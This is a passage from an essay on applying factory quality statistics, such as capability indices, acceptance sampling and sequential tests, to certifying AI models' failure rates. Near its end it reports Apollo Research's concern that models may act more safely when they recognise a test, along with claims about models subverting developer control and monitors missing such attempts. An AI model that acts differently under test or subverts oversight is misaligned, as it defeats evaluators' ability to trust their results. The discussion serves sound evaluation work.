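The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the scores follow a normal curve far beyond any the developer has seen. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 replies follow model A's distribution, and the remaining one, a detailed answer to a dangerous request, scores 90. The mean barely moves, the standard deviation rises to 10.2, and the index is 1.30. A normal distribution with that index would exceed the limit about 48 times per million replies, but the actual rate is about 1,030 per million. A sample of 500 replies would probably contain none of the severe ones, so the developer would have no sign of the problem.

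*Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) reports similar gaps in factory data, with 32 readings for each dimension. One dimension had an index of 1.332 and an expected 32 failures per million under the normal curve. A skewed distribution that fitted the readings better gave 874. For another dimension, the normal curve gave 0.01 failures per million and the better-fitting curve gave 295. For a third, the normal curve instead gave the higher estimate, nearly four times that of the fitted curve. Even the better-fitting curves are partly guesswork, because 32 readings contain very little information about events that happen a few times in a million.

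*Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes a family of indices for data that aren't normal. They replace the three standard deviations with the distance from the median to the 99.865th percentile, which is the same for normal data. In the example with severe replies, this index is about 1.18. If severe replies become twice as common, at 2 in 1,000, it drops to 0.57, because the 99.865th percentile then falls among the severe replies. The index hardly responds to the severity of failures that occur less often than about once in 740 replies. Severe failures therefore need a separate count, whatever index the developer uses for the rest.

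### Approval near the threshold

An index can mislead even when the normal curve is right, because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. In *Nonlinear Amplification*, Jiang and Yang calculate how strongly the failure rate reacts to an error in it. For a centered process, a 1 percent error in σ changes the rate by about

z φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) percent,

where z is three times the index, φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the share of the distribution below z. This comes to about 10 percent at an index of 1.00 and 17 percent at 1.33. The better the process, the less certain its failure rate.

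With 32 measurements, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by 12.7 percent. One factory dimension had an index of 1.334 and an expected 33 failures per million. Raising its standard deviation by 12.7 percent gives 211 failures per million, and lowering it by the same amount gives 2. Of the 500 dimensions, 151 had an index within 0.10 of the 1.33 benchmark.

In Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, the same researchers consider what to do about this. A process whose true index is exactly 1.33 passes a simple threshold about half the time, and more measurements don't help. They propose approving a process only if its estimated index clears the threshold by a margin:

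estimated Cpk ≥ 1.33 + k × SE, where SE ≈ √((1/9 + Cpk² / 2) / n).

The constant k depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad process than to reject a good one. If it is 19 times as bad, the tolerable chance that an approved process is bad is 1 / (1 + 19) = 5 percent, and k is 1.645. The estimate then has to reach about 1.69 with 32 measurements, but only 1.41 with 500.

In a simulation at the threshold with 32 measurements and a cost ratio of 20, the margin cut the expected loss from 8.05 to 0.53. That comparison overstates the rule's benefit, because it assigns a loss to approving a process with an index of 1.33, which the paper's own definition counts as capable. With the margin, 32 measurements and k = 1.645, the rule would also reject a process with a true index of 1.5 roughly four times in five, even though such a process has about a tenth as many failures as the benchmark allows.

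### An index made from a confidence interval

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, adapted the capability index to AI systems that are either right or wrong. Their method has four steps. The developer agrees on a minimum success rate with the people who will rely on the system, draws a test sample that represents the different kinds of cases, and estimates a 95 percent confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples at random from the original one. The last step is to calculate

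index = (mean − minimum) / (mean − lower end of the interval).

A value below 1 is unacceptable, 1 is the minimum, and anything above 2 is excellent.

This looks like Cpk, but the denominator is different. Cpk divides by the spread of single parts, which stays the same however many parts the engineer measures. The new index divides by half the width of a confidence interval, which shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a system succeeds in 96 percent of cases and the minimum is 95 percent. With 1,000 cases, the index is

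0.01 / (1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1000)) ≈ 0.8,

which is unacceptable. With 4,000 cases and the same success rate, it is 1.6. The index measures how confident the tester can be that the system meets the minimum, and says little about how comfortably it does so.

One expert whom Albertini and colleagues interviewed suggested using the index to compare models. This is risky because a model with a lower success rate can get a higher index if it was tested on more cases. A model that succeeded in 97 percent of 500 cases would get 1.3, while one that succeeded in 96 percent of 4,000 cases would get 1.6.

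Albertini and colleagues tried the method on two systems that companies already use. The first estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs. Its estimates had to fall within an expert's range for at least 70 percent of images, and did for 35 of 42, or 83 percent. The bootstrap interval ran from 71.4 to 92.9 percent, which gave an index of 1.12. They concluded that the company could consider deploying the system if monitoring continued.

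That verdict depends on the choice of interval. Bootstrapped intervals tend to be too narrow when the sample of right and wrong answers is small. With an exact binomial interval, the lower end is 68.6 percent and the index becomes 0.91, which would be unacceptable under the method.

The second system detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1 percent, and got an index of 1.98. The reported interval is about as wide as one from 1,100 cases. An interval based on all 9,033 would be narrower and give an index of about 5.6. The system clearly passes either way, but the index depends so much on the number of cases behind the interval that its size says little about the system itself.

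All four experts strongly agreed that bootstrapping was suitable and said they would adopt or recommend the method. Three strongly agreed that the index helps with deployment decisions. The fourth agreed in part, but asked why anyone needs another metric when the result is far from the limit, and doubted that people could set a limit for very abstract problems. Another expert pointed out that a sample with realistic proportions may contain too few cases of a rare but important kind, such as fraud. The experts' approval is weak evidence that the method works, because two of them worked on the tested systems and the researchers had presented the method to all four just before asking for their opinions.

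The method does improve on comparing an average with a requirement, because the developer has to fix the requirement first and an index above 1 means that the whole confidence interval lies above it. For a safety test, though, the interval and the limit (for example, "between 2.2 and 5.8 percent, with a maximum of 5") are more informative than an index and easier to interpret.

### Where 3.4 failures per million comes from

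Six Sigma, Motorola's quality program from the 1980s, is known for its target of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The name refers to a process whose nearer specification limit is six standard deviations from the mean, which is a Cpk of 2.0. But a centered normal process with that Cpk makes only about 2 defective parts per billion. The 3.4 per million is the share of a normal distribution more than 4.5 standard deviations above the mean.

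The difference is an allowance for drift. Coskun, Serteser and Ünsal explain in *Sigma metric revisited* that Motorola's engineers saw processes move about 1.5 standard deviations away from their targets over time, and included this shift in their estimates as "a form of insurance". People have argued about the shift ever since, as Gupta (2006) describes in a column. Another article in Quality Digest calls it a "completely spurious assumption". *Goal setting with Six Sigma mean shift determination* measures the shift in each process instead of assuming one.

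The allowance has no clear meaning for an AI system, because a reply that is right or wrong has no mean that can move 1.5 standard deviations toward a limit. The system can get worse over time, but there is no reason to expect the change to match what engineers saw at Motorola.

### Voting toward 3.4 per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, report reaching this target with language models that each make mistakes 5 percent of the time. Their system breaks a job, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small actions. Several models carry out each action, then software puts matching answers into groups and uses the answer from the largest group. The system starts with five answers and collects more, up to 13, if fewer than 60 percent agree.

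The argument is that a majority is rarely wrong if the models make mistakes independently. With n voters and an individual error rate p, the chance that more than half are wrong is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. For five voters and a 5 percent error rate, this gives 0.12 percent, or about 1,160 errors per million.

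The paper presents its error rates as results from three business uses, but states in an appendix that they "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". It doesn't report how many actions were tested, and confirming a rate near 3.4 per million would take about a million tested actions. For 13 voters, the formula gives 1.0 per million, not the headline figure of 3.4, so that figure seems to be the target rate.

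Even with independent mistakes, the voting rule wouldn't reach the target error rate on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply is safe. Three wrong answers out of the first five always match, and they make up 60 percent of the vote, which is enough for the system to accept them without asking for more. This happens about 1,160 times per million.

The bigger problem is independence. Patel and colleagues report that errors had a correlation of 0.42 when the same model answered repeatedly, 0.18 when they varied the temperature, and about 0.08 when the models came from different families. They also derive a limit on the error rate when mistakes are correlated:

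P(correlated) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P(independent) + ρ × p.

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. The formula gives an upper limit, so the real rate could be lower. But the limit is more than a thousand times the target of 3.4 errors per million, so it can't guarantee a rate close to the target.

The paper nevertheless says that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. That figure comes from solving the equation for 1 − ρ instead of ρ. For 13 voters, the formula guarantees the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. Shared mistakes are also common in practice, as Ba and colleagues' judge panels showed.

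Voting removes some random mistakes, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct a bias that all the models share. Disagreement among the models is also a useful warning. In one of their examples, the models split three to two over how serious a security flaw was, which prompted a person to review it.

But a system that relies on voting can be very sensitive to drift. If an update raised each model's error rate from 5 to 10 percent, the calculated error rate for a vote among 13 independent models would rise from 1 to about 99 per million. An allowance for drift in such a system has to be based on measurements of how much its models change.

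## Accepting or rejecting a model on a failure rate

The factory sequence ends with a decision to accept or reject. Acceptance sampling bases that decision on a random sample and a rule fixed in advance. During World War II, the US Army and Navy developed sampling schemes that led to a military standard in 1950 and the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974, according to Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024). Routine sampling of finished goods has since become less common, but regulators still require it for products such as drugs, medical devices and food.

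### Sample size, allowed failures and two risks

The simplest plan consists of a sample size n and a number of allowed failures a. The inspector accepts if the sample contains a failures or fewer. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to a.

A graph of this probability against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. The rule in the refusal test, which accepts up to 20 unsafe replies in 500, has this curve:

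| True unsafe rate | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | over 99% | 92% | 56% | 18% | 3% |

An ideal test would accept every model with a failure rate below the 5 percent limit and no others. This test has an 8 percent chance of rejecting a good model whose failure rate is 3 percent (the producer's risk at that rate) and an 18 percent chance of accepting a model at the limit (the consumer's risk). Allowing fewer failures would lower the consumer's risk but raise the producer's, and only a larger sample lowers both.

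*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find a plan that meets targets for both risks. The tester starts with no allowed failures, finds the smallest sample that meets the target for the consumer's risk, and checks the producer's risk. If the producer's risk is too high, the tester allows one more failure and tries again. The refusal test needs 1,040 replies with 40 allowed failures to bring both risks down to about 5 percent, with the producer's risk measured at a failure rate of 3 percent and the consumer's at 5 percent.

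### Allowing no failures

For a dangerous behavior, a developer may set a much lower limit, such as 0.1 percent, and allow no failures in the test. The probability that n independent replies are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping the consumer's risk to 5 percent therefore requires

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

A tester needs at least 2,995 replies, none of them unsafe, to claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate of unsafe replies is below 0.1 percent. The replies have to answer different, randomly drawn requests, because repeated replies to the same request give less evidence about the rate.

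This simple rule rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, passes with probability 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.22, so the test rejects it about 78 percent of the time. The test rejects a model at a tenth of the limit 26 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a model can fail only about once in 58,000 replies.

Allowing some failures makes the test fairer to good models, but it takes a larger sample to keep the consumer's risk at 5 percent:

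| Failures allowed | Replies needed | Chance of accepting a model at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% |

### Stopping early

A sequential plan can reduce the number of replies needed by checking the results after each one. The statistician Abraham Wald published the standard method in 1947. The tester tracks the ratio of the probability of the results so far at a bad failure rate to their probability at a good one. The ratio starts at 1. If the bad rate is 0.1 percent and the good rate is 0.05 percent, it doubles with each failure and shrinks by about 0.05 percent with each safe reply. The tester could accept the model when the ratio falls to 1/20 and reject it when the ratio reaches 5.

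A model with no failures then passes after just under 6,000 replies, and each failure adds about 1,400 to the number required. Three failures in the first 900 replies lead to rejection. On average, the test takes roughly 15,000 replies for a model that fails 0.05 percent of the time and 8,500 for one that fails 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 19,440 for the fixed plan. The consumer's risk stays below 5 percent even though the tester checks the results after every reply, for the same reason that Li's gambler rarely gets rich when nothing has changed.

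Klie and colleagues simulated such plans on data sets with known labeling errors, using 1 percent as a good error rate and 3 percent as a bad one. On a data set with 6.4 percent errors, the sequential plan needed an average of 92 sentences, compared with 585 for the fixed plan. The reduction was much smaller on a data set with 2.0 percent errors, which is between the two rates: 462 items instead of 682. To prevent very long tests, they recommend stopping at the fixed plan's sample size and applying that plan's rule.

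### Testing until the model passes

Repeating a fixed test until the model passes raises the chance of accepting a bad model, because the test, unlike a sequential plan, has no boundaries set to allow for repeated looks. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing the zero-failure test once, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in 10 attempts and a 64 percent chance in 20. Restarting the count after every failure has the same effect. A tester who waits for 2,995 safe replies in a row will get them from this model after about 19,000 replies on average. If only the successful run were reported, the 95 percent confidence stated on a certificate would be unjustified, because the model was bound to pass eventually.

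A developer who plans several attempts can divide the 5 percent risk among them. With five attempts at 1 percent each, every attempt needs 4,603 replies instead of 2,995. Tests of slightly different versions of the model also count as attempts. If a developer tests 20 versions that all have a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, on average one will pass, even though it is no safer than the others.

### How likely an accepted model is to be bad

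Göb and colleagues point out that two standards define the consumer's risk differently. In the ISO vocabulary, it is the probability of accepting something, given that it is bad. In JCGM 106, a guide to measurement uncertainty, it is the probability that something is bad, given its test result. A consumer's risk of 5 percent does not mean that 5 percent of accepted models are bad. Klie and colleagues confuse the two definitions when they treat the risk as a probability about batches that have already passed.

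The same test can accept mostly good models or mostly bad ones, depending on which models developers submit. Suppose they submit 100 models to the zero-failure test, and each has a true failure rate of either 0.05 or 0.1 percent. If 10 have the higher rate, about 0.5 of those and 20 of the other 90 pass, so about 2 percent of the accepted models are bad. If 90 have the higher rate, about 4.5 of those and 2.2 of the other 10 pass, so about two thirds of the accepted models are bad.

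Göb and colleagues recommend the ISO definition for designing a plan and the JCGM definition for interpreting a result. The JCGM figure requires estimating before the test how common bad products are. Factories can base this estimate on past inspections, but a developer of a new kind of model may have little to base it on.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The test so far assumes that every label is correct. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a judge that makes mistakes. The tester needs a large set of replies labeled by the judge and a small set labeled by both the judge and people. The tester uses the small set to estimate c, the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and f, the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags.

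If the limit on the true unsafe rate is L, a model exactly at the limit produces flags at the rate

L′ = f + (c − f) × L.

As long as the judge flags unsafe replies more often than safe ones, the true rate is below L exactly when the flag rate is below L′. If L is 5 percent and the judge flags 95 percent of unsafe replies and 2 percent of safe ones, L′ is 6.65 percent.

A flag rate slightly below L′ isn't enough, because L′ is an estimate too. For a consumer's risk of 5 percent, the model passes only if its flag rate is below

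L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/N + L² c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − L)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ].

N is the number of replies that only the judge labeled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe replies that people labeled. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the flag rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Having the judge label more replies shrinks only the first term.

The 5 percent risk is approximate, although Feng and colleagues call it a finite-sample guarantee. Their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, and they acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures or very small human-labeled sets. They also warn against choosing a judge on the same human-labeled replies that the test later uses. Trying several judges and keeping the most favorable one creates the same problem as repeating the test until the model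 passes.

### When judge labels help

The alternative is to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Feng and colleagues show that with unlimited judge labels and a large human-labeled set, the judge makes the test more likely to pass a good model if

(c − f)² > [ L² c(1 − c)/p + (1 − L)² f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ],

where p is the model's true rate. Suppose the limit is 25 percent, the true rate is 15 percent and the judge catches 95 percent of unsafe replies. The judge then helps if it flags fewer than about 12 percent of safe replies. Above that, the uncertainty in its false-alarm rate costs more than its extra labels are worth.

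Simulations with a 25 percent limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels gave similar results. The judge always caught 95 percent of failures, while its false-alarm rate ranged from 5 percent to at least 70 percent. The test wrongly passed bad models less than 5 percent of the time at every setting. When the judge's false-alarm rate was 5 percent, the test rejected far fewer good models than a test using only the human labels. When the rate was 50 percent, it rejected at least as many.

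Feng and colleagues also tested small models that classify online comments as toxic or hateful, and used existing human safety labels for replies from Alpaca 7B, an older chat model. Better judges again helped more. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually rejected fewer good models than the new test. It starts with the failure rate in the human-labeled set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates in that set and in the large set. The new test has the advantage of showing whether a weak result comes from the judge's misses or its false alarms.

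A few human labels can give a very misleading estimate of a judge's false-alarm rate. In four examples with the same judge and hate-speech classifier, each using 25 human-labeled tweets, the estimates were 0, 8, 16 and 53 percent. The researchers chose these examples to show how the methods can disagree, so they aren't typical. In the example with the 53 percent estimate, the classifier was wrong 41 percent of the time, above the 30 percent limit. But the high false-alarm estimate raised the limit on the judge's flag rate to 67 percent. The flag rate was 45 percent, so the classifier passed. A test using only the human labels would have rejected it.

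### When the limit is far below the false-alarm rate

All of these limits are much higher than a developer would set for a dangerous behavior. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent and the judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe replies. The limit on flags is then

L′ = 0.01 + (0.90 − 0.01) × 0.001 = 0.01089, or 1.089 percent.

A model that never fails still has a flag rate of 1 percent, so only 0.089 percentage points separate a perfect model from one at the limit. Suppose the tester has unlimited judge labels and knows the catch rate exactly. The perfect model has an even chance of passing when this gap equals the safety margin:

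0.00089 = 1.645 × √(0.999² × 0.01 × 0.99 / m₀), so m₀ ≈ 34,000.

The tester therefore needs about 34,000 human-labeled safe replies for a 50 percent chance of passing a perfect model, and about 77,000 for an 80 percent chance. Without the judge, people could label 2,995 replies, find no failures and certify the same model every time.

The condition for a useful judge leads to a similar conclusion. If a model's true failure rate is 0.05 percent, a judge that catches 90 percent of failures would help only if it flagged fewer than about 1 in 4,400 safe replies. This limit is rough because failures are so rare, but it is more than 40 times lower than the false-alarm rate in the example.

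A fall in the judge's false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.9 percent would also more than cancel the gap of 0.089 points. The rate could differ by this much between two models with different writing styles, so the human-labeled replies should come from the model under test.

### Having people check every flag

The tester can avoid most of this work by having people check every reply that the judge flags. If those people make no mistakes, false alarms no longer affect the result, and the rate of confirmed failures is c × p. For a model at the limit, that rate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 percent. The zero-failure rule then requires

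n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0009), or 3,328 replies.

The judge labels all the replies, and people read only those it flags, about 33 if the model is perfect. This also changes which judge is best. A judge that catches 99 percent of failures but flags 5 percent of safe replies would be a poor choice for the corrected test. When people check the flagged replies, this judge would need 3,025 replies and give people about 150 to read, which is a small amount of reading in exchange for missing fewer failures.

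This method doesn't measure the failures that the judge misses. If the judge catches only 50 percent of failures instead of 90, finding none in 3,328 replies supports an upper limit of 0.18 percent on the failure rate, not 0.1 percent. The tester therefore has to know the catch rate, but it is hard to estimate from a model that rarely fails, because 3,328 replies would contain only about three unsafe ones at a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

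The usual solution is to test the judge on unsafe replies from other models or from deliberate attacks. If the judge catches 90 of 100 such replies, its catch rate on replies like them is probably at least 84 percent. But it may be worse at recognizing this model's own failures, for example if they resemble the borderline replies on which Messing's judges consistently disagreed. To check this directly, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged replies. If the model's failure rate were at the limit, missed failures would make up only 0.01 percent of replies, and ruling out that rate would take almost 30,000 unflagged replies without a failure. People could instead test the model without the judge by reading 2,995 random replies, about a tenth as many.

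### What a lot is for a model

A lot is the batch of goods that a customer accepts or rejects, such as a crate of shafts. ISO 2859 has separate parts for isolated lots and for a continuing series of lots from one process. The closest thing to a lot for a language model is a set of stored replies, such as everything it wrote last week. If the set contains 10,000 replies, finding no unsafe replies in a random sample of about 2,590 is enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 10 in the whole set are unsafe.

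A release decision is a judgment about a process, so any change to the model's weights, settings or standing instructions, or to the requests it receives, calls for a new test. A factory can inspect every part in a rejected lot and keep the good ones, but the developer of a rejected model has to retrain it or add a filter, and then test the result from the beginning.

Testers may also be unsure which version of the model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. A test of the final version can't show how earlier versions behaved, so a certificate for internal use has to cover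 the versions that staff and automated systems run.

Sampling also assumes that inspection doesn't change what is inspected. Measuring a steel shaft doesn't change its diameter, but Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to distinguish tests from real use may behave more safely during tests. The 2,995 safe replies would then be a sample of the model's behavior in tests rather than in real use, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of its test behavior more precise.

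### What developers report and outsiders ask for

Developers' published results often leave out the information needed to apply these methods. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* found that Anthropic had switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, a science test, and that many of OpenAI's reported results don't include the number of trials. These are capability scores, but a claim of zero failures also can't be interpreted without the number of trials. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that the results of tests on unreleased models are mostly unavailable outside the companies.

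In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that many people still question the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose their methods and findings, and refuse any payment that depends on the result. An evaluator whose fee depended on a pass would have a reason to keep testing until the model passed. Evaluators with access to internal records could also find failed attempts that the developer didn't report.

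*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that test suites, thresholds and grading rules are evidence that auditors must be able to examine. For an acceptance test, auditors also need the sample size, the number of failures allowed, the judge's error rates and a record of every attempt. Independence and transparency make these easier to check, but they don't determine the consumer's risk.

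Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) includes two claims about whether a model subverts its developers' control, and they need different evidence. One is that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity to do so. This is a claim about a process, and no number of clean trials can show that the rate is zero. After 2,995 clean trials, the rate could still be just below 0.1 percent, or nearly 1,000 attempts in a million uses.

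The other claim is that the model never attempted subversion during internal use. The records of that use are finite, so evaluators could in principle check them all. But if they rely on a monitor that catches 90 percent of attempts, it would have a 10 percent chance of missing a single attempt.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If each report included a new zero-failure test with a limit of 0.1 percent, a model with a true failure rate of 0.01 percent would pass four in a row only 30 percent of the time. Evaluators who repeat the test quarterly therefore need to allow some failures, use larger samples, or decide in advance what happens when a good model fails by chance.

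## Which prompts a certificate covers

An acceptance test supports a claim about the requests that the tester sampled. For a language model, those requests usually come from a list that researchers wrote, while the certificate has to describe what users will ask. This leads to an objection to certifying behavior rates at all:

1. An industrial certificate rests on a sample from the population it describes.
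2. Test prompts are rarely a random sample of the requests a model will receive.
3. A model's failure rate differs between kinds of requests.
4. Therefore, a rate measured on test prompts need not hold in use.

A larger test doesn't answer the objection, because adding prompts of the same kind only makes the estimated failure rate for that kind more precise. If a model failed equally often on every kind of request, any list of prompts would give the right rate, so the objection is stronger the more failure rates differ between kinds of request.

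### What test prompts represent

The claim about industry is somewhat idealized. Car-safety agencies crash a few cars into a standard barrier at a fixed speed, which is not a random sample of accidents. The results are useful for comparing cars, but they don't estimate injury rates on the road. Evaluators can compare models in the same way with a fixed set of harmful requests.

The claim about test prompts is harder to dispute. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that people almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark, and report the score because they expect it to generalize. But researchers pick safety prompts that are harmful or tricky rather than typical, so the failure rate on them can be far higher than in use, or lower if users find a trick the researchers missed. The tested task may also differ from the real one. For example, Batalis notes that a model's ability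 to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols isn't direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

Official guidance covers part of this gap. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) evaluate 22 AI models on three benchmarks, using NIST's distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. Their statistical model, which treats each question's difficulty as a random draw, estimated accuracy on the larger set more precisely than a simple average did, but it required extra assumptions.

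The benchmark still determines which requests count as similar, so the confidence interval doesn't account for kinds of requests the benchmark leaves out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices for valid evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In a March 2026 report, NIST describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings.

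### Crossing a limit without changing the model

Suppose a model replies unsafely to 0.01 percent of ordinary requests and 5 percent of borderline ones, such as questions about drug doses. If 1 percent of requests are borderline, the behavior rate is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 0.06 percent,

which is below a limit of 0.1 percent. If the borderline share grows to 3 percent, the rate becomes

0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 5 ≈ 0.16 percent.

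The model now exceeds the limit, although nothing about it has changed. It crosses the limit when about 1.8 percent of requests are borderline. A news story or a new group of customers could easily cause a shift of that size.

Even before the shift, borderline requests make up 1 percent of the traffic but cause five sixths of the failures. The certificate therefore depends mostly on them, and a tester who misjudges their share of the traffic by a factor of two gets the overall failure rate wrong by nearly as much.

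### How much wording matters

Failure rates can also depend on how the same request is written. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, such as capital letters, colons and line breaks. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The median spread across ten formats was 7.5 points. The models tested are now several generations old, and the prompts included worked examples whose format changed too.

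Some of the measured variation across prompt wordings comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent when software scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. When a judge model read its written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings fell from 28 points to 0.5.

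The average score can stay steady across wordings while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Only 73 percent of the questions were answered correctly in all 12 wordings or incorrectly in all 12. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four models. The interaction between wording and example accounted for 54 percent of the variability on individual examples, and a single wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. Such effects partly cancel out over many probes, as does the interaction between judges and replies.

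Newer models are still sensitive to messy input. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested typos, odd spacing, added text and paraphrases on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, the most damaging change to words or spacing lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points, and the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Choosing the most damaging change slightly exaggerates these effects, because some of the differences are due to chance.

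In the same study, a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases. Input changes accounted for about half the variance in most open models' results and over a quarter in the commercial models'. Each prompt ran only once, so these shares include the models' own randomness and are upper limits. Messing's estimate of 4 percent for wording concerned the judges' instructions, so it doesn't conflict with these shares.

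### Rewording harmful requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on safety in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They prepared five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Five models answered every version at temperature 0, and a Claude model judged the replies. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew unsafe replies.

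| Model | Original wording | Average of the five | Worst single version | Unsafe in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

No single version of the requests caused the most failures for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most often on the original wording, but another 13 percent of the requests got a safe response in that wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. For the other models, this share was between 5 and 9 percent. Rewording also caused models to refuse harmless requests. Of 250 such requests, between 6 and 18 percent were answered in the original wording but refused in another.

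The paper's title accurately describes the last column but not the average. For three of the five models, the original wording gave a higher unsafe rate than the average of the five versions, partly because rewording sometimes weakened the request. According to the judge, the indirect question kept the harmful intent only 82 percent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the models' randomness could explain the extra failures. Repeating the original wording five times produced no new failures in GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3, but they didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. Judge errors could also explain some of the extra failures, since a request counts as failed if the judge labels the reply to any version unsafe. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe replies at random, about 4 percent of requests that always got safe replies would appear to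 fail in at least one of the four rewordings.

### How users' requests change

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how real requests differ over time and between users. Its data come from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The paper compares sets of English requests using MAUVE, a similarity score that is close to 1 when two sets are alike. Sets drawn at random from the whole collection scored 0.96.

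They also tested whether the differences matter for training. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on requests from one period, user group or place. The user groups were based on how early people had started using the service and how heavily they used it. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on requests from the test setting, and picked the better answer or declared a tie.

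| Training and test requests differed in | Similarity (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost to the twin | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper summarizes these results as a "73% average loss", which is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose most comparisons with answers that are only slightly worse. The result for user groups is puzzling because their requests were the most alike of the three, yet the models lost as often as they did between places. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so the twins may have trained on near-copies of some test requests, which would exaggerate the effect.

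The study's similarity scores fell as the time between requests grew, and later requests tended to be longer and more specific. A sample of last year's requests may therefore be a poor guide to this year's. The study didn't measure safety, so it can't show how much the rate of unsafe responses would change as a result.

### Matching the certificate to its use

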